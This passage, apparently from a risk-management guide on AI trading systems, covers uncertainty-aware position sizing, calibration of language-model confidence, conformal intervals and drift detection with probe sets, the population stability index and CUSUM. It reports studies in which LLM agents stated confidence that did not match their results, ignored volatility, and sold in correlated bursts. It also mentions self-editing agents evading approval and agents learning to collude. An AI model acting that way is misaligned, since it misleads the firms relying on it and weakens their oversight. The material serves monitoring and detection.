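The effect of model uncertainty on exposure depends on the period used in the formula. If a system applies the formula to a single day, a standard error of 10% a year lowers the exposure only from 0.50 to 0.4995. Random movements partly cancel from day to day, while an error in the estimated average accumulates, so the error becomes significant only over longer periods. A system that sizes positions one day at a time can therefore use this formula and still make almost no allowance for model uncertainty. The period should be as long as a forecasting error is likely to last.

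A stricter approach is to prepare for the worst plausible average return. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Adaptive Robust Utility Maximization and Hedging*, Chen and Ludkovski (2019) treat both the average return and the volatility as unknown. They choose the position that performs best under the worst values in a confidence range, and update the range as returns arrive. If volatility is fixed at 20% and the standard error is 1%, the worst average return in a 95% range is about 2% and the exposure is 0.26. Once the standard error passes 2%, the range includes zero, and a system that can't sell short holds nothing. The risk officer needs to know which kind of rule the system follows, because a sudden stop may be a fault under one and correct under the other.

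Shrinking positions based on uncertainty alone can reduce profits. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, tested a model that ranks up to 100 American shares linked to AI. A second model estimated how wrong each ranking was likely to be. This estimate had a correlation of 0.62 with forecast strength, so sizing positions inversely to it cut the positions that earned the profit. The formula above avoids some of this because a stronger forecast raises the numerator. Sanderink recommends cutting only the most uncertain 15% of positions, each by 30%.

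### Measuring uncertainty from outside

Disagreement among models is the easiest measure to obtain. If four models forecast returns of −8%, 0%, 8% and 16%, their average is 4% and their standard deviation is 10.3%. How uncertain the average is depends on the correlation ρ between the errors of the N models:

variance of the average's error = observed variance × (1 ÷ N + ρ ÷ (1 − ρ))

If the models' errors are independent, the standard error of their average is 5.2% and the exposure is 0.47. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error rises to 16.6% and the exposure falls to 0.30. The same level of disagreement is therefore more worrying among similar models, because it does not reflect the errors they share. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, accordingly recommends monitoring both how accurate the members of an ensemble are and whether they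 fail together.

The officer should record the forecasts before the models see one another's answers. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents proposed portfolios, criticised them and revised them. In a debate of four agents over five rounds, their cash holdings started between 10% and 50% and ended between 55% and 61%. In one severe-stress scenario, three set-ups that assigned models differently produced identical portfolios with equal weights. Agreement after a debate is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts are reliable. Forcing two agents to keep most of their original positions raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.14 across 35 scenarios, but the gain nearly vanished when a third agent joined, so it may not carry over to other systems.

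Asking one model the same question repeatedly is cheaper, but the variation in its answers may show only how erratic the model is. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) replayed each trading situation three times and required a trade each time. One model changed its choice in 35% of cases and two others in 90% to 95%, but all three picked trades about as well as chance.

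A conformal prediction interval uses past errors to put a range around a forecast. *ARTEMIS* (2026) gives the usual form:

interval = forecast ± q

where q is the (1 − α)(1 + 1/n) quantile of the last n absolute errors, and α is the share of outcomes that may fall outside. For a 90% interval and 250 errors, q is the 226th smallest. The interval then contains the outcome at least 90% of the time, provided the errors are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Markets break this condition. The usual remedy is a rolling window of recent errors, but then the interval widens only after some forecasts have missed.

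The width of a forecast interval indicates how uncertain the system should be, and its coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside it, shows whether the width was right. In *Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage*, Han and Lin (2026) forecast the next day's price range for 11 exchange-traded funds and the shares of 50 large companies from 2012 to 2025. Their 90% intervals, built from the latest 250 forecast errors, covered 90.0% of outcomes in both groups. On the 156 days that followed a reading of 30 or more on the VIX, an index of the volatility that option traders expect, coverage dropped to 75.8% for the funds and 77.6% for the shares.

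Long calm periods had pushed the errors from earlier crises out of the window. When Han and Lin stored some of those errors separately and used them when the VIX was high again, coverage rose to 84.8% and 86.2%, and the intervals became about 30% wider. Adding the same number of recent errors, or of old errors from all market conditions, helped much less. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the 156 days fall within only 13 periods of stress.

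Prediction intervals can keep their coverage in a crisis, depending on the method. In *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (2025), 95% conformal intervals covered 80.0% of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index from February to April 2020, while those from a conventional volatility model covered 94.6%. The risk officer should therefore calculate coverage separately for stressed days and compare it with the coverage of a simple alternative model. Over 20 independent days, a 90% interval should miss twice on average, and five or more misses would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The officer should also count misses on the loss side separately, because *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) points out that a guarantee of overall coverage doesn't guarantee coverage on that side alone.

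The turbulence index of Mark Kritzman and Yuanzhen Li measures how unusual a day's returns are, given past volatilities and correlations:

turbulence = (r − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (r − m)

Here r lists the day's returns, m lists their past averages, and C is the covariance matrix. For the example fund, the index averages 4, the number of strategies. On a day when all four strategies fall by two standard deviations, the index is 10. On a day when two rise and two fall by that amount, it is 20, because strategies with positive correlations rarely split that way. The fund loses 1.3% on the first day and nothing on the second, so the index measures how unusual the returns are, not how much the fund loses.

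The index also rises with volatility, so if every movement doubles, the score quadruples. Dividing the score by what the same movements would score with zero correlations removes this effect and gives 0.63 for the joint fall and 1.25 for the split. Another weakness appears with many assets, because inverting the covariance matrix gives the most weight to its smallest eigenvalues, which are noisy.

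All of these measures can miss a change in how the data relate to returns. Suppose good news used to precede rising prices and now precedes falling ones. If the news looks the same as before, any uncertainty score calculated from it will too. Sanderink proves a version of this and reports a case in which the ranking model's forecasts had a slightly negative rank correlation with later returns in 2021 and almost none in 2024, although volatility gave no warning. Averages of the uncertainty scores ranked a random bad day above a random good day about 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. An index based on how accurate recent rankings had been did so 72% of the time.

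Stopping trading when that index was low did not make the strategy more profitable. It reduced the worst loss in crises only from 7.4% to 6.7%, and it lowered the return per unit of risk. The tests were historical simulations of one group of shares, and the ranking model missed its accuracy target in the final 14 months. The tests support using realised errors to detect a failing model, but they only weakly support using those errors to decide when to switch the system off.

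### Whether a language model's stated confidence means anything

A language-model agent can write that it is 90% sure. The number is calibrated if such statements come true nine times out of ten. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) names expected calibration error as the most common measure. Forecasts go into groups of similar confidence, and then

expected calibration error = Σ (share of forecasts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

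Suppose an agent makes 100 forecasts with 90% confidence, of which 60 come true, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 55 come true. The error is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 5 = 17.5 percentage points.

Models in 2025 were often overconfident. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that Qwen-32B gave near-certain forecasts for events that happened half the time. GPT-4.1 was well calibrated up to about 70% confidence and much less accurate above it. When the instructions asked for the forecast as a story, two Claude models were underconfident, giving 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. Changing the instructions alone can therefore undo a model's calibration. Newer models may do better, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (August 2026) still describes stated confidence as an unreliable guide to accuracy and notes that it can stay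 high while trades lose money.

Ghosh and Devarakonda (2026), in *FinBench*, warn that a model slightly better than chance will lose money in the long run if it is consistently overconfident and sizes its positions by the usual betting rules. The Kelly rule, which maximises long-run growth, stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of capital on an even-money bet with a probability p of winning. If the true probability is 52%, the right stake is 4%, and the typical result after 100 bets is a gain of about 8%. If the model instead estimates 60%, the stake is 20%, and the typical result is a loss of about 71%.

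The firm can correct stated confidence with a separate formula fitted to past forecasts and outcomes, such as Platt scaling or temperature scaling. The forecasts must concern events after the model's training, or the test will measure memory instead of forecasting skill. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses prediction-market questions that were settled after training. A correction fitted in calm markets can fail under stress, just as conformal intervals can, and there may be too little data to fit another. Estimating an accuracy of 60% to within ten percentage points takes about 90 independent forecasts. Until the firm has that many, it is safer to keep stated confidence out of the sizing rule.

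### Plotting behaviour against uncertainty

The system may not respond to a rise in uncertainty, so detecting the rise isn't enough. To check for a response, the risk officer can choose an uncertainty measure that the system does not control and calculate it before each decision. The officer subtracts the measure's average at approval and divides by its standard deviation to put it on a common scale, then records five kinds of behaviour and plots each against uncertainty.

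| Behaviour | Calculation | Cautious response to more uncertainty | Harmless reason for a different response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | Positions ÷ capital | Falls | Forecasts have become stronger |
| Turnover | Value traded ÷ capital | Rises briefly during cuts, then falls | Clients add or withdraw money |
| Concentration | Σ (share of positions)² | Stays level or falls | The system sold its easiest holdings first |
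| Order urgency | Share of volume traded at any available price | Stays level or falls | A lender demands cash |
| Abstentions | Decisions without an order ÷ all decisions | Rise | The system must trade to meet a limit |

A regression then estimates the slope b:

behaviour = constant + b × uncertainty + c × volatility + residual

Including volatility in the analysis separates a response to model uncertainty from ordinary volatility targeting. Daily averages are a better unit of analysis than individual trades, because trades on the same day share the same market conditions. Barton and colleagues found that treating positions as independent made their error margins about 2.5 times too narrow.

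Suppose that at approval the system's exposure fell by 0.20 for each standard deviation rise in uncertainty, with a standard error of 0.04. Over the past three months it has fallen by only 0.02, with a standard error of 0.05. The difference is 0.18 and its standard error is √(0.04² + 0.05²) = 0.064. A difference 2.8 times its standard error is unlikely to be chance, so the flatter slope deserves investigation. A positive slope would be more urgent, because the system would be adding risk as its forecasts became less reliable.

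A flat slope can be harmless when exposure is already low. In the formula for exposure, raising the standard error from 20% to 30% lowers exposure by 0.10, but raising it from 30% to 40% lowers it by only 0.05. The officer should therefore compare slopes over the same range of uncertainty. A position limit can also hide the system's response. If the system's target exposure is 2.0 in calm markets and 1.6 under stress, but the limit is 1.4, its actual exposure stays at 1.4, so the record should include the target exposure before the limit is applied.

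When forecasts change along with uncertainty, dividing exposure by the forecast return removes the effect of the forecast. In the example, this ratio is 12.5, 10 and 6.25 at standard errors of 0, 10% and 20%, whatever the forecast. If the ratio rises under stress, a higher forecast return can't be the reason.

A calm quarter provides little evidence of how a system responds to rising uncertainty. If uncertainty varies half as much as it did at approval, the standard error of the slope doubles, making it hard to distinguish a system that no longer trades more cautiously under uncertainty from one that still would. Only a test with artificially conflicting or missing inputs can reveal the difference before the next crisis. The officer should also estimate separate slopes for days when uncertainty is rising and days when it is falling, since a system can sell quickly but buy back slowly. Changes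 in the slope over many months are a form of drift.

### What agents did in falling and volatile markets

Wang (2026) shows such a difference in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, which tested six language models on the American stock market of 2020, 2022 and 2026 in 91 runs. Every fifth trading day, the agents could choose up to ten of 56 large companies or hold cash, using prices and headlines already published. In some runs, Wang hid the names and dates to make it harder for a model to recognise the period.

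When the market peaked in February 2020, the agents had 69% of their money in stocks on average. At the low 23 trading days later they had 14%, and by the end of June, after most of the recovery, they had 42%. They cut their holdings about six times as fast as they rebuilt them. The agents sold near the bottom and missed much of the rebound, though a risk officer looking only at the fall would have seen strong caution. In 2022, when the index fund lost 18.6%, each of the six models lost less on average because they held much of their money in cash.

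Wang also removed the headlines from two models' inputs. The agents' average share in stocks rose by 3.8 percentage points, although the margin of error (−2.2 to +9.6) includes zero. Caution about the missing information would have lowered that share. The headlines had not improved the agents' decisions, so losing them may not have made the forecasts worse. The test still suggests that agents don't reliably cut their positions when an input disappears.

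These systems do follow explicit rules. One sentence asking for 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets lowered one model's share in stocks by 30.3 points and its largest drawdown by 9.4 points. A firm can therefore use the instructions to set how the system responds to uncertainty. Deleting a sentence could remove that response, so the officer needs to measure its slope again after every change to the instructions.

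Barton and colleagues found that language-model agents trading live showed almost no caution as volatility rose. They examined 6,400 positions that the agents had opened and closed in crypto futures in June and July 2026, and sorted them into six bands by the market's volatility in the previous 24 hours. Volatility in the top band was nearly six times that in the bottom band, but median leverage was 5.0 in all six, and position size rose slightly with volatility. The share of positions closed by force because losses had used up the collateral rose from 0.7% in the calmest band to 4.3% in the most volatile, and the median loss rose from 0.11% to 0.98%.

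Owners set each agent's risk level on a five-step slider, and this setting affected leverage far more than market conditions did. Owners who chose a high setting may also have preferred volatile coins, so a link between volatility and position size across all agents doesn't prove that any single agent took larger positions as volatility rose. Most accounts used simulated money, and the researchers work for the company that runs the platform. There is also reason to distrust written caution, because agents that stated how far the price could move before a forced closure suffered one in 5.8% of cases, compared with 1.2% for those that did not.

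In earlier tests, *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) found language-model strategies too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. An article in the CFA Institute's *Enterprising Investor* cautions that the meta agent in Ang and colleagues' system learns from past forecast errors, but a crisis may produce errors unlike any on record.

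Systems that only give advice can also change how much risk people take. *SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested advisers in Chinese funds from 2021 to 2026, using simulated investors whose behaviour was based on 7,199 real customers. In the falling market up to October 2022, the best language model scored 62.1 and a fixed rule using the same customer profile scored 61.0, on a measure that includes the quality of the conversation. On investment results and risk control over the full period, the fixed rule was slightly ahead, at 64.9 against 64.1. A risk officer can use such a rule as a simple baseline.

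### Caution by one firm and selling by many

Cutting exposure as uncertainty rises protects one firm, but many firms that follow the same rule will sell at the same time. Suppose five funds each have $500 million of capital and hold 40% of it, $200 million, in the same share. When their estimates of uncertainty rise, each cuts its holding to 25% of capital by selling $75 million. If every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 2%, one fund's sale lowers it by 1.5%, and sales by all five lower it by about 7%. That fall may raise their estimates of uncertainty again, and any funds that had borrowed would be forced to sell more.

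Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated this kind of reaction in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. They recorded how language models trade a position, then had hundreds of agents that decide the way the models did trade in an artificial market. A shock the size of the 2010 Flash Crash, when American shares plunged and recovered within minutes, lowered the price by 9.2% on its own. Adding 400 agents that sell when prices fall increased the drop to 17.3%. Real markets have more kinds of buyers, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect.

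Agents that share a model sell in bursts in practice. In an earlier trading contest with real money, about 3,500 accounts all used the same model. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 occasions in 21 days on which at least ten of these accounts sold within ten minutes. Other traders were usually buying at the time, so most of these bursts were not crashes.

Even a sensible safeguard can make many agents sell at once. Barton and colleagues calculated that automatically closing each crypto position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position, mostly by avoiding forced closures. But if thousands of agents buy at similar prices and use the same 2% rule, they will all sell at nearly the same price. The calculation assumed that every sale would go through at the current price, which is unlikely when so many agents are selling.

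One remedy is to reduce positions gradually. If the five funds spread their sales over ten days, they sell a total of $37.5 million a day instead of $375 million at once, which gives buyers time to arrive. If no buyers come, the price still falls just as far, but later. Each fund also has a reason to break the schedule and sell ahead of the others, because the first to sell gets the best price. A large fund still benefits from selling slowly, since its own orders move the market. An individual whose agent sells $5,000 of shares gains nothing by waiting, so slowing such agents would require a rule from the broker or the agent's provider.

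Another option is to vary the triggers across funds. If all five funds sell when turbulence reaches 14, a reading of 15 leads to the full $375 million in sales. With triggers at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18, the same reading leads to $225 million in sales, some of them probably on earlier days. A reading of 20 sets off all five funds either way, so variety helps more in moderate stress than in extreme stress. Using different measures adds variety only if the measures don't rise together, and using different models may add little, as the identical portfolios in the experiment by Huang and colleagues suggest. A firm can at least avoid round numbers and default settings that others are likely to use.

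Both remedies leave the firm with more risk than it wants for a time, and it may be unable to carry that risk if it is already at its limit. The firm can avoid this conflict by allowing for model uncertainty before the stress begins. A fund that ignores model uncertainty holds 0.50 of its capital in calm markets and has to sell $125 million to reach 0.25, while one that assumes a standard error of 10% from the start holds 0.40 and has to sell $75 million. If the 4% forecast is right, the smaller position costs the fund 0.4% of its capital a year in expected return.

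## Detecting drift in a system that keeps learning

A system's caution under uncertainty, like any other behaviour the firm tested, can weaken after approval. Drift is a change over time in the data, in the relation between data and returns, or in the system's policy. The firm wants some change, because refitting a model every quarter achieves nothing if the model never trades differently. The risk officer therefore has to find out what changed and whether the firm would have approved it.

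### Changes in the data, in returns and in the policy

Suppose a system buys shares after good company news because such shares used to gain 0.3% by the next day. When a recession makes good news rarer, the data have drifted and the system buys less, but its forecasts may still be sound. If shares begin to fall after good news, the relation between data and returns has drifted, and the same purchases lose money. If the system begins to buy twice as much after the same news, its policy has drifted.

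| What changed | How the risk officer can detect it | Usual response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Compare recent inputs with older ones | Check the data feed and the forecasts; retraining may be unnecessary |
| Relation between data and returns | Compare forecasts with later returns | Retrain the model or stop the strategy |
| Policy | Put the same inputs to the old and new versions | Find the cause, then approve or reverse the change |

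Researchers call a change in a model's inputs virtual drift and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes real drift. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, shows that common detectors confuse the two. In tests on artificial data, a detector that compared only inputs missed every change in the relation. Detectors that tracked the model's errors also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, which would lead a firm to retrain for little gain. Retraining in that case used 2,000 labelled examples and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 5 points in one test and 26 in another when the relation had changed.

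Oda's alternative trains two classifiers to tell old observations from recent ones, one using only the inputs and the other using the outcomes as well. If adding the outcomes makes the two periods easier to tell apart, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. In 40 artificial runs, the method raised no false alarms, missed no changes and identified the type of change correctly each time. But it needed 500 to 1,650 observations after a change, which is two to six and a half years of daily data. It would suit a system that makes hundreds of forecasts a day, though forecasts made on the same day are not independent.

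In a crash, recent inputs may barely overlap with older ones. Oda's method then reports that the periods cannot be compared, because no earlier data show what usually follows such inputs. Risk officers should expect this result in the first days of a crisis, when they most want a confident diagnosis.

Outcomes also arrive late. When Oda delayed them by 1,000 observations, the method detected real drift exactly 1,000 observations later. Sanderink monitors a model that ranks shares by their expected return over 20 trading days, and shortens the wait by comparing each ranking with the returns so far. In a historical simulation, this raised alarms a median of 25 trading days earlier than a slow average of completed outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a firm with only one detection method will not know its blind spots, and Oda's tests support this.

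### Why profits reveal a changed policy late

Suppose the firm expected one strategy in the example fund to earn 10% a year with 10% volatility, and a change in its policy has cut the expected return to zero. After one year, the typical shortfall is only as large as its standard error, and it takes four years to reach twice the standard error. The change may even raise profits for a time, for example if the system has started selling insurance against crashes.

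Decisions provide evidence much faster. If the system used to buy in 20% of its decisions and now buys in 35%, the new share is almost four standard errors above the old one after a hundred decisions, which an active system makes in a day. But the same policy may buy more often when market conditions change, so live decisions alone cannot show that the policy changed.

### Probe sets

A probe set is a fixed collection of market situations that the risk officer runs through each new version of the system to see whether its outputs have changed. Because every version receives identical inputs, a difference in outputs cannot be due to a change in the market.

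The officer might collect 200 situations. Each must contain everything the policy uses, including current positions, available cash and the limits in force. Some should come from calm markets and some from crises. Others should lie close to the point where the approved version switches from holding to buying, because a small change in policy shows up there first. The officer runs the approved version on the set several times to measure how much its decisions vary when the policy hasn't changed. Every new version is then tested on the same set before it trades. For an online learner, which has no separate versions, the officer can copy the system every evening and test the copy with learning switched off.

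Suppose two runs of the approved version differ in 12 of the 200 situations, and a new version differs from the approved one in 30. The larger number suggests that the system has changed, and the direction of the change matters more than its size. If 24 of the 30 new answers call for a larger position and 6 for a smaller one, the new version takes more risk. If each answer were equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 700 cases.

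Ross and colleagues tested seven language models on 64 scenarios. These scenarios could serve as a small probe set for checking whether a new version of a system responds differently from the previous one to inputs such as the recent trend or the analysts' views.

A probe set reveals changes only in the situations it contains, and those resemble the current market less over time. The officer can add new situations each quarter while keeping the old ones, but the approved version must be run on the additions too, so the firm has to keep it in working order. Testing single situations also misses a policy of raising the stake after each loss, which becomes visible only over several days of simulated trading. The probes should stay out of the training data, because a system trained on them may keep responding to them as before while its behaviour changes everywhere else.

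### The population stability index

The population stability index reduces a change in the mix of answers to one number. Lenders use it to check whether their current customers still resemble those on whom they built a credit model. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, call it the most widely used measure for that purpose. The formula is

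index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

If the approved version answers buy, hold and sell in 20%, 60% and 20% of situations, and a new version in 35%, 30% and 35%, the calculation is:

| Answer | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new ÷ old) | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.084 |
| Hold | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.693 | 0.208 |
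| Sell | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.084 |
| Index | | | | | 0.38 |

The usual rule of thumb is that an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that these cut-offs don't account for the number of decisions or categories. For live decisions in three categories, an unchanged system's index exceeds about 6 ÷ (number of decisions) one time in twenty, which is 0.20 for 30 decisions and 0.006 for 1,000. A reading of 0.15 from 30 decisions could therefore easily be chance, while 0.02 from 1,000 is almost certainly a real change but may be too small to matter. With 100 decisions in ten equal categories, an unchanged system's index exceeds 0.1 more than a third of the time.

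Instead of relying on the conventions, the officer can simulate thousands of samples of the right size from the old proportions, calculate the index for each, and see how often chance alone produces a value at least as large as the observed one. On a probe set, both versions respond to the same situations, so it is better to compare the observed index with the index between repeated runs of the approved version.

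The index becomes infinite if a category is empty, for example because the new version never holds. du Pisanie and colleagues suggest the overlap between the two sets of shares as an easier measure to explain. Here the overlap is 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 70%, and it stays finite when a category is empty. Neither measure detects a reversal. If a new version buys everything that the old one sold and sells everything that it bought, the shares remain 20/60/20 and the index is zero, although 40% of the answers have reversed. The officer therefore still needs to compare the versions answer by answer.

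Calculating the index on both live decisions and the probe set helps to show whether the market or the policy has changed. If the index is high for live decisions and close to zero for the probe set, the market has probably changed and the policy has not.

### CUSUM and the price of an early alarm

A change too small to notice in one day's figures can become clear over a month. CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds up small deviations until their total is unlikely to be due to chance. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) illustrates it with a rise in the average of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to see amid the daily scatter.

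The officer takes a daily measure, such as turnover, subtracts its baseline average and divides by its baseline standard deviation. Then

new total = old total + standardised reading − allowance, or zero if the result is negative

An alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold. The allowance is usually half the shift the officer wants to detect. If turnover rises by one standard deviation and the allowance is 0.5, the total grows by 0.5 a day on average and passes a threshold of 5 after about ten days. A second total with the signs reversed detects falls.

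A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and a longer delay. With an allowance of 0.5 and independent readings that follow the bell curve, the averages are:

| Threshold | Days until a false alarm | Days to detect a rise of one standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 340 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 930 | 10.4 |

The average run length is the average wait for a false alarm, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. Each step in the table adds two days of delay and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) derives the general result that the average run length grows exponentially with the threshold. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Lorden proved that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest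 possible as false alarms become rare.

A CUSUM designed for large changes is slow to detect small ones. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, it takes about 140 days to detect a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation. Lowering the allowance to 0.125 and raising the threshold to about 13 cuts this to about 80 days with the same rate of false alarms, but a rise of one standard deviation then takes 15 days to detect instead of ten. An officer who wants to detect both small and large changes quickly can run two CUSUMs, one with each pair of settings.

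Even CUSUM is slow when applied to profits. For the strategy whose expected return fell from 10% to zero, a CUSUM tuned to exactly that change would take about 20 months on average to detect it, if the officer accepted one false alarm every five years.

False alarms are more frequent with real readings than in the table. Today's exposure usually resembles yesterday's, so one unusual week can push the total over the threshold. The baseline is also an estimate. An average from 50 days is typically wrong by 0.14 standard deviations, and an error of that size in the wrong direction shortens the wait for a false alarm from 930 days to about 300.

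### Following trading costs and position sizes

Aldridge and Krawciw propose a monitor for policies that a firm cannot inspect. It follows the covariance between trading costs and position sizes, on the reasoning that a policy which begins to react to costs in a new way has changed. Their test uses an artificial policy:

position = other inputs − reaction × cost, kept between −1.5 and 1.5

Cost has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The policy's reaction to cost starts at 0.2, so a cost one standard deviation above average lowers the position by 0.2. At period 300 the reaction jumps to 1.2. The positions stay inside the limit, so no limit alarm sounds, and the policy's results may even improve when measured by its own objective.

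The monitor expresses the policy's dependence on cost as regret, which is the average loss, by that objective, from choosing the position that suits the average cost instead of the actual one. Aldridge (2026), in *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance*, proves that

regret = −∫ covariance(cₛ, position chosen at cₛ) ÷ s ds, for s from 0 to 1

where cₛ = average cost + s × (actual cost − average cost). As s goes from 0 to 1, the cost moves from its average to its actual value, and the integral adds up the position's response along the way. If the response is a straight line, the integral is exactly half the ordinary covariance with its sign reversed. For the test policy this gives

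regret = ½ × reaction × variance of cost

which is 0.10 before the change and would be 0.60 after it. The position limit, which binds in a quarter of the later periods, reduces the second figure to 0.53. Half the covariance is then 0.45, too low by about a seventh. The full covariance, 0.90, is always an upper bound.

The passive version of the monitor calculates half the covariance between costs and positions over the last 20 periods. The replay version can re-query the policy to find the position it would have chosen at each of 16 costs between the average and the actual one, with all other inputs held fixed. Both versions raise an alarm when their estimate of regret is four standard deviations above its average in the approved period.

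| | Passive version | Replay version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average before the change | 0.128 | 0.107 |
| Average after the change | 0.413 | 0.502 |
| Alarm level | 0.445 | 0.251 |
| Delay in the main test | 55 periods | 7 periods |
| Average delay over 30 runs | 16.3 periods | 5.5 periods |

Even after the change, the passive version's average estimate is below its alarm level, so the alarm sounds only when chance pushes the estimate higher. The alarm level had to be set higher because other inputs also move the position, which adds noise. Replay cancels this noise by comparing each decision with the one the same policy would have made at a different cost.

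The delay of 55 periods came from one unlucky random run, so the 30-run averages are a fairer comparison. The main test was lucky with false alarms, since neither version raised any in the 100 periods set aside to check for them. Over the 30 runs, the replay version was above its alarm level in about 1% of such periods. Setting the level at three standard deviations shortens its average delay to 4.3 periods but raises that share to 2.3%. At five standard deviations, the average delay is 8.3 periods and the share is 0.3%.

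The mathematics holds only if the decisions come from an optimiser whose objective is linear in cost and otherwise stays fixed while the monitor measures it. A portfolio optimiser that takes the cost of each trade as given can meet this condition. A large fund whose own orders raise the cost per share does not meet it, and a language-model agent that simply writes orders may not optimise any fixed objective. The replay version includes a partial check, because an optimiser's response must build up steadily as cost moves away from its average. When the condition fails, the covariance can still show that behaviour has changed, but it no longer bounds regret.

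The test kept the variance of cost constant, so it could not reveal a problem that arises under market stress. If the volatility of costs doubles, their variance quadruples, and the regret of an unchanged policy with a reaction of 0.2 rises from 0.10 to about 0.40. That is far above the replay version's alarm level, so the monitor would report policy drift in a crisis when only costs had changed. Dividing the covariance by the variance of cost avoids this because it leaves only the reaction. Replaying a frozen set of costs also works, and turns the monitor into a probe set.

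Aldridge checked the formula on seven problem classes and eight cost distributions, which supports the mathematics but doesn't show how well the monitor would work on a trading desk. The evidence for detection comes from artificial data with one abrupt change, and Aldridge and Krawciw say that nobody has validated the monitor on production data. They also recommend an alarm for unusually low readings, to catch the weak responses of agents that have learned to collude.

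### Vendor updates and edited instructions

A system's policy can drift even when the system has learned nothing, because the vendor of a rented language model can replace it overnight. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that such an update could shift a strategy's returns while every component still passes its own checks. They cite a news-trading strategy tested by Didisheim and colleagues, whose Sharpe ratio was 1.5 with a language model of 110 million parameters and 4.1 with one of 405 billion. The comparison shows how much the strategy's performance depends on the language model, but it does not document a silent update, and Aldridge and Krawciw report no measured case of one.

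They suggest that a firm that uses a vendor's forecasts in its own portfolio optimiser can detect a bad update from the losses that the forecast errors cause. This would be slow with daily share forecasts. If a share moves by 2% a day and good forecasts vary by 0.2%, replacing the forecasts with random numbers that vary by the same amount would raise the average squared error by only about 2%.

Querying the vendor's model directly is quicker. Suppose the officer sends the same 20 questions every morning, and the model normally changes 5% of its answers each day. On an ordinary day, about one answer will differ from the reference set. After an update that alters 15% of all answers, about four will, and a CUSUM of the daily count would detect this within a few days. Aldridge and Krawciw want contracts to guarantee this access in a sandbox, a test environment separate from live trading, and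 a record of which model version produced each answer. The version number helps only if the vendor changes it every time the model is altered.

Even a short edit to a system's instructions can have a large effect. A CFA Institute article on the system of Ang and colleagues calls this "prompt drift" and describes it as a persistent problem in deployed language-model systems. The article is an opinion piece that relies on other people's studies and applies none of them to live trading. But in Wang's tests, a one-sentence instruction to hold cash did have a disproportionately large effect.

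The meta agent of Ang and colleagues needs a person's approval only for its more important edits. The number of edited words is a poor measure of importance, since deleting "not" from a sentence can reverse its meaning. It would be better to run the edited version on the probe set and require approval if more answers change than normally differ between repeated runs of the old version. The article adds that self-revision may be riskiest under stress, when the pressure to adapt is greatest and the information is noisiest. Including crisis situations in the probe set would show whether an edit made in one bad week has changed how the system would behave in the next bad week.

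### Separating fast change from slow change

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes abrupt drift, gradual drift (old and new patterns alternate until the new one takes over), and incremental drift (a single pattern changes continuously). A check that compares each version of the system only with the previous one can miss incremental drift.

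Suppose the owners retrain a system every month, and each version raises its average exposure on the probe set by 0.02. An alarm that goes off when exposure changes by 0.05 between successive versions would stay silent, but over a year exposure would climb from 1.00 to 1.24. Twelve changes of that size in random directions would typically leave exposure within about 0.07 of where it began, so something is probably pushing every retraining the same way, such as a reward based on profit but not risk.

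The officer can find this by comparing each new version with both the last version and the approved one.

| Difference from the last version | Difference from the approved version | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | Small | The policy is stable |
| Large | Large | The latest update changed the policy |
| Small | Large | Small changes have added up, or an earlier jump remains in place |
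| Large | Small | The latest update reversed an earlier change |

The firm can use the history of month-to-month differences to tell apart the two explanations in the third row. An earlier jump appears as one large difference, whereas accumulated change appears as a run of small differences in the same direction. The firm should keep the original baseline even after it approves a new version, because replacing the baseline with every update removes the comparison that reveals slow change. ESMA also expects firms to consider accumulated changes.

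A policy can move far from the approved version without becoming worse. To check whether it has become worse, the firm can run the approved version alongside the live one on current data, without sending the approved version's orders to the market. If market volatility doubles and both versions halve their positions, the live system is responding as the firm intended. If only the live version keeps its positions at full size, its policy has drifted in a dangerous direction.

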